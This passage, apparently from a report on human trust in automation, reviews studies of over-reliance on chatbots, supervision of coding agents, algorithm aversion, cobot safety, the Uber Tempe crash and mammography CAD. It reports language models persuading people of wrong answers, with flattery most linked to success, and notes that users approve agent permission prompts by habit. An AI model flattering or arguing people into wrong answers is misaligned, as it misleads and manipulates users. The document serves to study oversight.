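The other experiment gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a limit, and followed its wrong answers at a similar rate (72.3% and 74.6%). By contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues found that freelance developers handed more work to AI under a one-hour limit, reusing more of its output directly and going back and forth with it less. This may be because typing a question uses up much of 30 seconds, whereas an assistant can save a developer a good part of an hour. If so, time pressure should increase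 reliance only when using the machine is quicker.

In the first experiment, people who reported greater trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which fits the idea that people credit machines with superior ability. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. Both results are correlations, so they do not show that trust caused the errors.

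### Fluent wording and missing feedback

Human advisers hedge and sometimes admit that they do not know. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports Shaw's view that AI advice carries few such signs of doubt, so people have fewer cues to question it. An experiment can test whether wording matters by comparing conversation with a bare answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. In the first experiment, the adviser was a language model that argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never during the first four discussions. The fifth discussion showed how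 much participants still relied on it.

When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, though the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People relied heavily on the model from the start, rather than learning to trust it as it proved right, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

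The questions were deliberately hard. Students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, about as many as they would by guessing. The experiments therefore show how people treat advice they can hardly judge, and specialists working in their own field might do better. But people often ask an assistant because they do not know the answer, and many never find out whether its answer was right.

Conversation persuaded people much more than a plain statement of the assistant's recommended answer did, so people were responding to more than the machine's authority. Of the persuaders' strategies, flattery was most strongly associated with success. In the fourth experiment, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. That could mean that people thought the models were more capable, or that the models argued better.

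People may also accept wrong advice when they would otherwise admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and the experiment rewarded accuracy. At work, someone who admits they don't know may ask a colleague or look up the answer. The experiment used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it doesn't show whether people would react the same way to an assistant that is usually right.

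### Overseeing an agent

A person using an agent has to judge finished work and usually has to decide what would count as evidence that it is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent through six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

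Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What happened | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
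| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, people never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, although most of them had done more checking than the task required. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The life-support operators knew which readings to open, whereas these programmers had to devise their own test.

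That makes verification time-consuming. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. One said afterwards that they had accepted code because reproducing the work would have taken too long. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Both results are consistent with people saving effort, but beginners may also miss defects because they cannot think of the right test, which is a different problem from an expert not bothering to run it.

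Visible failures may briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so this is only weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

Many agents also ask permission before they run a command or change a file. In interviews that preceded the experiment, regular AI users described approving commands without examining them. The experiment did not test this, because the agent edited the code without asking. But the earlier findings on rare failures give reason to expect users to miss harmful requests. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, its user will see a harmful request about once every ten days. Reading every request carefully for 30 seconds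 would take 50 minutes a day, so a user who approves them by habit saves time and is almost always right.

### When people resist wrong advice

People accept wrong advice less often than this in some settings. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded 24 trivia matches in which 23 experienced players worked with a choice of 16 AI agents. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. Teams switched from a correct answer to an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. They more often failed to adopt a correct suggestion when their own answer was wrong (3.9%).

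Unlike the participants in the chatbot experiments, these players were experts, committed to an answer before seeing any advice, could discuss it with teammates, and learned over many rounds which agents made mistakes. The study cannot show which of these differences protected them, but it does show that people using language models do not always accept wrong advice at high rates.

Wrong advice still did harm when it agreed with a mistake the team had already made. When one agent backed the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues count this as under-reliance because the team ignored a correct suggestion, but the team had also accepted wrong advice from the other agent. The agents' confidence scores helped little because picking the more confident side when humans and AI disagreed worked hardly better than chance.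 Players also trusted features such as quotations from the question, which were not the best predictors of whether an agent was right.

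## When do workers trust a machine too little?

Manzey and colleagues found that people who had already seen an aid fail were less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. The same experience can make people give up on a machine that does the job better than they do. A manager who shows inspectors a collection of an inspection camera's mistakes to reduce over-reliance may lead them to overrule the camera when it is right. If they scrap sound brackets as a result, the errors are hard to notice because customers never receive those parts.

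### False alarms

Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. If the bracket camera raises ten false alarms for every real crack, as in the earlier example, there is a 15% chance that 20 red lights in a row will all be false. Even a careful inspector may well stop fetching the gauge after doing so 20 times for nothing.

That would usually be a mistake. At the costs assumed earlier, a 2-euro check of a red-lit bracket saves about 164 euros on average.

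However, the inspector may not have time for all those checks. If 5,000 brackets pass in a shift, the camera shows about 55 red lights, and at two minutes each the checks take almost two hours. If an engineer made the camera more sensitive after a missed crack, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, the checks would take eight and a half hours. The inspector would then have to ignore some red lights even if they trusted the camera.

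### Losing faith after a mistake

People also abandon algorithms that give forecasts or recommendations. In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and predict from application data how well business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model did on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

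Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. The same thing happened in a task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

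People seemed to judge the model and the human by different standards. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

This research concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Readers often take it to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. The paper's title states that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, which is compatible with people losing trust after seeing an error. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people relied heavily on a chatbot from the start and pulled back when they saw it make mistakes. The size of the aversion is less certain. Dietvorst and colleagues had seen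 weaker results in some similar studies, so they repeated one experiment with more than 1,000 people.

### Letting people adjust the answer

A small amount of control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When using the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32% of people chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

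The amount of control people had over the model hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used it.

The kind of control mattered. In another of the studies, some people could replace ten of the model's 20 forecasts with any number they liked. Of this group, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of people who could not change its forecasts, but the first group's forecasts were no more accurate. Some made large changes that cancelled out the model's advantage. Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

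None of this shows that people became better at recognising the model's mistakes. The method also suits numbers better than yes-or-no decisions, because an inspector cannot slightly adjust a red or green light. The participants were students and online workers making a few forecasts, so the results do not show whether a token amount of control would satisfy staff who use a system for months.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) reports a related field experiment in Japan, in which workers who stock drinks machines were unwilling to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, although they had incentives to increase sales. They mainly blamed the extra work, and high performers were more likely to ignore the advice. When the researchers asked workers to predict sales of new products and built those predictions into the algorithm, some workers began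 to follow it, and high performers were then more likely to do so. This gave workers a larger role than letting them adjust the algorithm's answer, because they contributed knowledge to the system.

### What overrides cost in warehouses and shops

Companies have good reasons to let staff overrule software. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes how automatic pricing pushed a textbook to $23 million, and how thousands of products went on sale for a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Whether ordinary overrides help depends on what the person knows that the system does not.

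At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software told packers which box to use and how to fill it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and found a better solution. At other times they could not or did not want to follow a complicated packing plan exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

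Sun and colleagues adapted the software to the packers. Their new version predicted when someone was likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages it targeted, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. Overriding the software by choosing a larger box doesn't prove distrust, because a packer may think well of the software but find its plan too fiddly.

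At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices and managers can lower them further. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), three of the four of whom worked for Zalando, tested these overrides by secretly blocking some of them. Their first experiment covered about 33,000 products and included only the half of the overrides that the company's forecasts ranked as least profitable. Blocking them cut revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. Some of these products would otherwise have lost money, so the 237% is a poor guide to how much money the company gained.

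The second experiment, run in eight countries, blocked overrides regardless of their quality. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, but there was no statistically detectable change in profit. Blocking the half of overrides that the forecasts ranked higher reduced profit, while blocking the lower half appeared to increase it, though that increase could have been due to chance.

Managers knew about new fashion trends that were hard to turn into data, which may explain their successes. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could set a different price in each. In interviews, managers said they distrusted the algorithm partly because they could not see how it worked.

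At a retailer of car parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that newer products have little sales history for software to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and worsened forecasts when managers were under pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives.

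Some overrides concern timing. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who kept putting off orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. The study attributes this to behavioural biases, and it is hard to see what private knowledge would explain both.

Removing human discretion can also make work slower. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which an algorithm, instead of managers, assigned cases to some analysts. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had apparently been matching cases to analysts in ways the algorithm did not. Suggesting a completion date, by contrast, raised the share by about 4 points.

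### Fear for jobs and distrust of management

Workers may object to a machine because of what they think their employer will do with it. Leichtmann, Hartung and colleagues (2023), in *New Short Scale to Measure Workers' Attitudes*, surveyed 556 German manufacturing workers about mobile cobots. Of these, 201 worked for four companies that planned to introduce such robots but had not yet done so. On a five-point scale, workers were slightly positive about the robots' effect on their tasks (3.47) and slightly negative about the social effects, such as isolation and job loss (2.80).

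| What workers reported | Correlation with positive attitudes to the robots |
|---|---|
| Feeling in control of the robot | 0.50 to 0.59 |
| Feeling competent to use it | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Trust in management | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Support from the company during change | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Feeling that their job was insecure | −0.22 to −0.44 |

Job insecurity had the strongest link with attitudes of any organisational factor, but its correlation of −0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variation. Trust in management accounts for at most 8%. Part of the link with job insecurity comes from the questionnaire itself, because one of its three attitude scores includes the fear of losing jobs to robots. The link was just as strong for workers' feelings and intentions towards the robots, so this overlap does not explain all of it.

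The survey measured attitudes at a single time, so it cannot show that insecure workers go on to reject a robot's help. In a case study of cobots at a German healthcare manufacturer, Trinkwalder also concluded from observations and 27 interviews that emotional responses were critical to whether employees accepted the robots (*Drivers of Acceptance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2025). But people's attitudes before they use a robot may not last. Nenna, Zanardi and colleagues found no significant link between students' negative attitudes toward robots and their trust in a cobot after working with it (*Addressing Trust and Negative Attitudes Toward Robots in Human-Robot Collaborative Scenarios*, 2024), though with only 17 students they could easily have missed one.

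Distrust of managers can even make workers more willing to accept a machine, since employees who suspect their boss of favouritism may welcome a system that takes the decision away. WashU Olin (2021), the business school of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a 15-day experiment with 50 workers who picked products in an Alibaba warehouse. The researchers wanted to know whether people think an algorithm assigns work more fairly than a person, who might have favourites. Workers who believed that an algorithm had set their workload were 17.9% more productive on average, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication.

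Consulting workers might help with several of these problems, since it gives them some control and gives designers information the system lacks. The drinks-machine experiment is the most direct evidence for this here, though only some workers in it changed their behaviour.

### Both errors in the same workforce

An inspector can ignore the camera's red lights, because most are false, yet pass every green-lit bracket without looking. Different people can also make opposite errors, and an average will hide them. If a system is right 90% of the time, and half the staff accept everything it recommends while the other half accept 80%, the average acceptance rate is 90%. That looks like perfect calibration, even though no one accepts 90% of the recommendations.

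The trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied sometimes trusted an AI teammate too much and sometimes too little when deciding whether it could answer without asking them. Because wrong answers could lose points, teams could mute an AI for the rest of a game. After one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

Compared with the best timing in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones missed by more, an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost useful answers. Warning every team about AI mistakes might have helped most of them act sooner, but the ninth would probably have lost more points.

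## What happens when people work beside robots and automated vehicles?

A robot arm that moves the wrong way can hit a person within a second, whereas people usually have time to correct wrong advice from a decision aid. For example, someone may find a cracked bracket in the warehouse, or a customer may send it back.

Suppose the bracket factory buys a cobot that picks up each bracket and holds it out to the inspector. If the arm moves when it should stay still, the inspector might take one second to notice and step back. In that time, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 25 centimetres. At 2.3 metres per second, it could already have hit anyone within reach. Alertness may prevent an injury at the slower speed but probably not at the faster one, so the robot has to slow down before anyone comes near it.

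### How shared workspaces protect people

*How to achieve human-centered automation* (Legler and Bullinger, 2025) reports an experiment with a heavy industrial robot on a floor divided into zones. In its own zone, the robot moved at up to 2.3 metres per second. It slowed to 0.5 metres per second when it entered the zone it shared with a person, so that it could stop immediately in an emergency. The person waited in a marked safety zone until the robot had stopped, and stepping out early triggered an emergency stop. Once the two were working together, the robot moved at 0.25 metres per second.

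These protections covered the robot's approach better than the shared work. The cell's laser sensors did not operate during the shared task, when the person had to be close to the arm. The low speed still limited the danger, but the person had to notice a wrong movement and step back.

Engineers in real factories face similar compromises. EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a Slovenian factory where a cobot does much the same job as the one imagined for the brackets, lifting parts that weigh 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms and holding each one still while a worker inspects it. Engineers had to run it below full speed to comply with regulations on speed and force, but fast enough to keep up with production. The permitted force depends on which part of the body the arm might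 hit, so the same movement can pose a greater risk to a short worker than to a tall one. Because the parts are sharp as well as heavy, the engineers also planned the arm's path to keep it out of people's way.

EU-OSHA lists two remaining physical risks: unforeseen malfunctions, and collisions if workers ignore the safety distances. Watching the robot closely would help with both, but the robot's behaviour gives workers little reason to do so. At 600 to 700 lifts a day, a full-time worker would see well over 100,000 lifts a year, nearly all of them alike. In the three-task experiments, people with other work to do monitored a machine poorly when it behaved this consistently.

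### A robot that moved the wrong way

In Legler and Bullinger's experiment, 48 people did an assembly task with a KUKA robot in a model factory. In each cycle, the robot brought a front axle carrier, a large car part. The participant adjusted its height by moving an open palm up or down, then attached eight strips of hook-and-loop tape. The researchers told participants to stop and return to the safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal, and not to start attaching tape while the robot was moving. They also said faster work would earn more money, but later paid everyone regardless of speed.

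Participants thought they were controlling the arm with their palm, but an experimenter was secretly steering it. To simulate a failure, the experimenter made the arm jerk in the opposite direction for about ten seconds, until the part was too high to reach, and then let the participant lower it normally. Each participant completed four scenarios of about five minutes, each with five assembly cycles. Two of the scenarios included failures, always in the first and third cycles.

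Half the participants had a status display made up of lights on the robot and a screen. The lights shone white when the robot was working alone, green during shared work and orange during a failure. The screen showed the robot's current and future positions, a countdown, and a written explanation of any failure. The other half did the same work with the lights and screen off, and often kept working after a failure as if nothing had gone wrong.

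| In cycles with a failure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Failures disregarded in the first cycle | 47% | 5% |
| Failures disregarded in the third cycle | 42% | 3% |
| Median time spent adjusting the height before assembly | 9.6 seconds | 12.8 seconds |

Legler and Bullinger had expected the display to raise trust, but it lowered trust after failures. Both groups rated their trust at just under 5 on a seven-point scale after a practice round. After failures, trust stayed high among people without the display but fell among people with it, to 3.7 in one of the scenarios. The display made no difference to trust when nothing went wrong, and it had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the robot in future. A company that judged the display by a trust survey might therefore decide to remove it, even though it had made people behave much more safely.

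People without the display probably saw that something was wrong. They had no second task to distract them, and the mood ratings they gave every ten seconds dipped during failures, as the other group's did. Legler and Bullinger concluded that these people trusted the robot too much and chose not to react. If so, this differs from the problem in the gauge experiments, where people missed the faults because they had too much to do.

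The participants may have carried on for reasons other than overtrust. They may have judged, correctly, that a slow robot in a supervised experiment was unlikely to hurt them. They may also have thought their own poor hand signals caused the jerky movements. An orange light and a written message would have removed any doubt about whether they were at fault.

The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Among people without the display, those with higher trust were somewhat more likely to disregard failures, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Based on a statistical model, the display seemed to work partly by lowering people's trust during one of the two failure scenarios, but not during the other. The evidence that the display changed behaviour is much stronger than the evidence about how it did so.

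The researchers inferred "disregard" from timing. They counted a failure as disregarded if assembly began less than 8.5 seconds after the shared work started. They calculated this threshold by adding half a second for a very quick height adjustment to the ten-second failure, then subtracting two seconds to allow for inaccuracy. The gap between the groups remained when they removed that allowance. But participants were supposed to return to the safety zone, so the measure could miss people who only waited for the arm to settle.

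More than two-thirds of the participants were probably students, and the whole study took about an hour. Each person met four failures in 20 cycles, far more than a worker would expect from a factory robot. People might react differently to an orange light they see only once a year, or might learn to ignore one they see every day. The experiment also provides little evidence about working in a hurry, because participants did not report feeling more rushed when the researchers halved the time allowed for the shared work in some scenarios.

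The display might also work less well in a factory. The experimenters caused the failures themselves, so they knew when each one was happening. A robot that misreads a worker's hand may not detect its mistake, and the light would then stay green while the arm moved the wrong way. A worker who had learned to watch the light might be worse off than one who watched the arm.

### What injury records can show

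Legler and Bullinger designed the failures they studied so that nobody would get hurt, so researchers have to use official records to study real injuries. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports held by the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

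Deaths are rarer. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, from the US government's institute for workplace safety research, reports 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. According to the trade magazine ISHN's *The human robot interface*, 83% of the robots involved were stationary, and 78% of the deaths occurred when a robot struck the worker.

These counts may well be too low. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* counts deaths found through a keyword search of records, which would miss any case whose description did not use the expected words for a robot. Severe injury reports also leave out minor injuries and near misses. Nobody can turn the counts into a rate without knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long.

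In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 75.7% of claims involved robot arms used for collaborative work in a shared workspace. Without knowing how many people work with each type of robot, we can't tell whether this work is more dangerous than work with fenced robots or just more common. About 58% of claims involved contact with objects and equipment, but 21% involved overexertion or bodily reactions, which misplaced trust seems unlikely to explain.

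Even a detailed description of an accident may not show whether misplaced trust contributed to it. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page on workplace hazards, mentions a robot that pinned a worker against a steel safety pole after the worker entered its working range to do maintenance. The worker may have trusted the robot to stay still, but may equally have thought it was switched off, been in a hurry, or never learned how to shut it down safely.

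To show that misplaced trust caused an injury, an investigator would have to find out what the worker expected the robot to do and what they had good reason to expect. The investigator would also need some evidence that the worker would have acted differently with a more accurate view of the robot. Injury reports are rarely written to answer these questions. They also leave out the times when workers step into a robot's path without being hit, even if half the staff of a factory do so regularly.

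### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, left far more evidence about what the human operator was doing. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. The group paid an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency.

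The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash using data from the car, video from inside it and the operator's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
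| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve and entered the straight road where she was crossing |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Its system had kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it tracked her as a new object and no longer used her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not built it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

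The designers had also limited the system's braking. When the system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. If the crash was unavoidable by then, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The designers were therefore relying on the operator in the situations the system handled worst.

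The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to stop the car. The NTSB calculated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

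The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". As in the experiments, a person stopped watching a familiar machine and attended to something else. But researchers assigned the competing tasks in the experiments, whereas this operator chose hers, and the NTSB also described her behaviour as deliberate. There is no measure of how much she trusted the car. She may have thought it could drive safely without her, or she may have been bored and taken a risk she knew about. Calling her complacent does not establish which, and Dekker and Hollnagel criticised using such labels as explanations.

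The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that the company contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency. The impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing also contributed.

Several of the company's decisions had made the operator's attention more important and harder to maintain. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator could have spotted the pedestrian, and their presence might have discouraged the first from watching television. The remaining operator also had to record events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

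The company banned phone use and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. It said that managers made random checks, but could not document how often. This operator had never been reprimanded and had earned a performance award a few months before the crash.

The company had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its system was driving. It feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the car's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

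When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. The second operator and the cameras make it more likely that someone is watching the road, and the braking changes can help a pedestrian even if neither operator is watching.

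### How much evidence comes from real workplaces?

Most studies of trust in robots take place in laboratories, and Trinkwalder describes most studies of cobots the same way. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles about many kinds of robots, including 19 experiments but only four case studies. Ten articles did not define trust, and nine measured it with questions made up for the study.

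Recent experiments have mainly tested how trust changes after a robot makes a mistake. Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, studied 39 people in virtual reality. Their trust in a cobot fell after it failed, and fell further when the failure was severe. A clear explanation of the failure partly restored it. Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, had 80 students build block towers or guide a ball along a path with a real cobot. Unexpected movements made people feel less safe than other errors did. Trust recovered better when sound and visual signals made the robot's actions clear.

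These results may be consistent with Legler and Bullinger's, whose display lowered trust after failures, because a display could make a failure harder to ignore and also help people regain trust afterwards. Regaining trust is useful if an engineer has fixed the fault, because people can get on with their work. But if the fault is likely to recur, renewed trust may bring them back within the robot's reach too soon.

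In an experiment reported in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025), 40 students assembled keyboards, first by hand and then with a cobot. Most chose to change the cobot's speed or the tasks it did. This often raised their productivity, but production frequently became less reliable, meaning that fewer products were on time and of acceptable quality. A manager who looked only at output per hour might miss the drop in reliability.

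The other experiment found that people can also be too reluctant to work with a robot. In *Adaptivity and Revealed Robot Aversion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gorny and Schäfer (2025) asked participants in a realistic production setting to decide whether to pass components to a coworker, either another person or an industrial robot. They found strong evidence of aversion to the robot.

Studies in working factories often have aims other than testing whether workers keep watching the robots. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared real workplaces to find out whether and why cobots made production more resilient, which is useful to a company deciding whether to buy one.

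In the Slovenian case study, some workers were afraid of the cobot at first, and many worried about losing their jobs. Training helped, but interviewees told EU-OSHA that using the cobot reassured people most. They reported no distrust and no incidents, which they attributed to safety training and to the cobot's programmed path. Workers also asked to learn how to deal with the cobot's errors, and some qualified to check it and fix malfunctions.

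This is encouraging, but it comes from at most five interviews about a single cobot, and nobody measured how closely the operators watched it. Operators might give the same positive account if they had all stopped watching a robot that had not yet failed. The company now plans to concentrate on fully automated robot cells, which are cheaper and easier to set up. In an earlier project it had decided that a fenced cell would suit the job better than a cobot, and a fence keeps people out of the robot's way however much they trust it.

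## How do professionals and service workers use AI advice in their own jobs?

Hospitals and customer-service companies have tested AI advice on a much larger scale than factories have tested cobots. Some of the evidence comes from field experiments, in which an organisation gives a tool to randomly chosen staff, or uses it for randomly chosen patients, and measures ordinary work. Much of the rest comes from trials in which professionals judge prepared test cases. These trials can show what experts do when the AI is wrong, but they usually include far more errors than experts would see at work.

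### Cancers the software did not mark

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that look suspicious. A British trial with 50 readers found that CAD made no significant difference to their average accuracy. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know what readers did when CAD missed a cancer, but that trial had only about 16 such cases.

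The researchers put together a new test set of mammograms from 60 women. Thirty had cancer, and computer-aided detection (CAD) had missed 20 of these cancers, marking the wrong place in 11 and nothing in nine. Twenty readers judged the set with CAD's marks. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without CAD.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
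|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, possibly because they were more reluctant to recall anyone, but the gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. The readers with CAD are unlikely to have done worse because they were less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

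Readers had good reason to find a lack of marks reassuring. In an earlier evaluation, CAD had put about two marks on each case, so an unmarked film was more informative than a marked one. All 20 readers had also taken part in the British trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier, and five found CAD's marks more useful than before.

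Alberdi and colleagues suggested that some readers stopped searching too soon, while others saw an abnormality but decided it was harmless because CAD had not marked it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they judged test cases, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that the readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

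Their eye movements changed much less. On those cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These small changes seem unlikely to explain such a large loss, so readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. However, these are averages for a whole mammogram, so readers could also have missed one important spot without changing them much.

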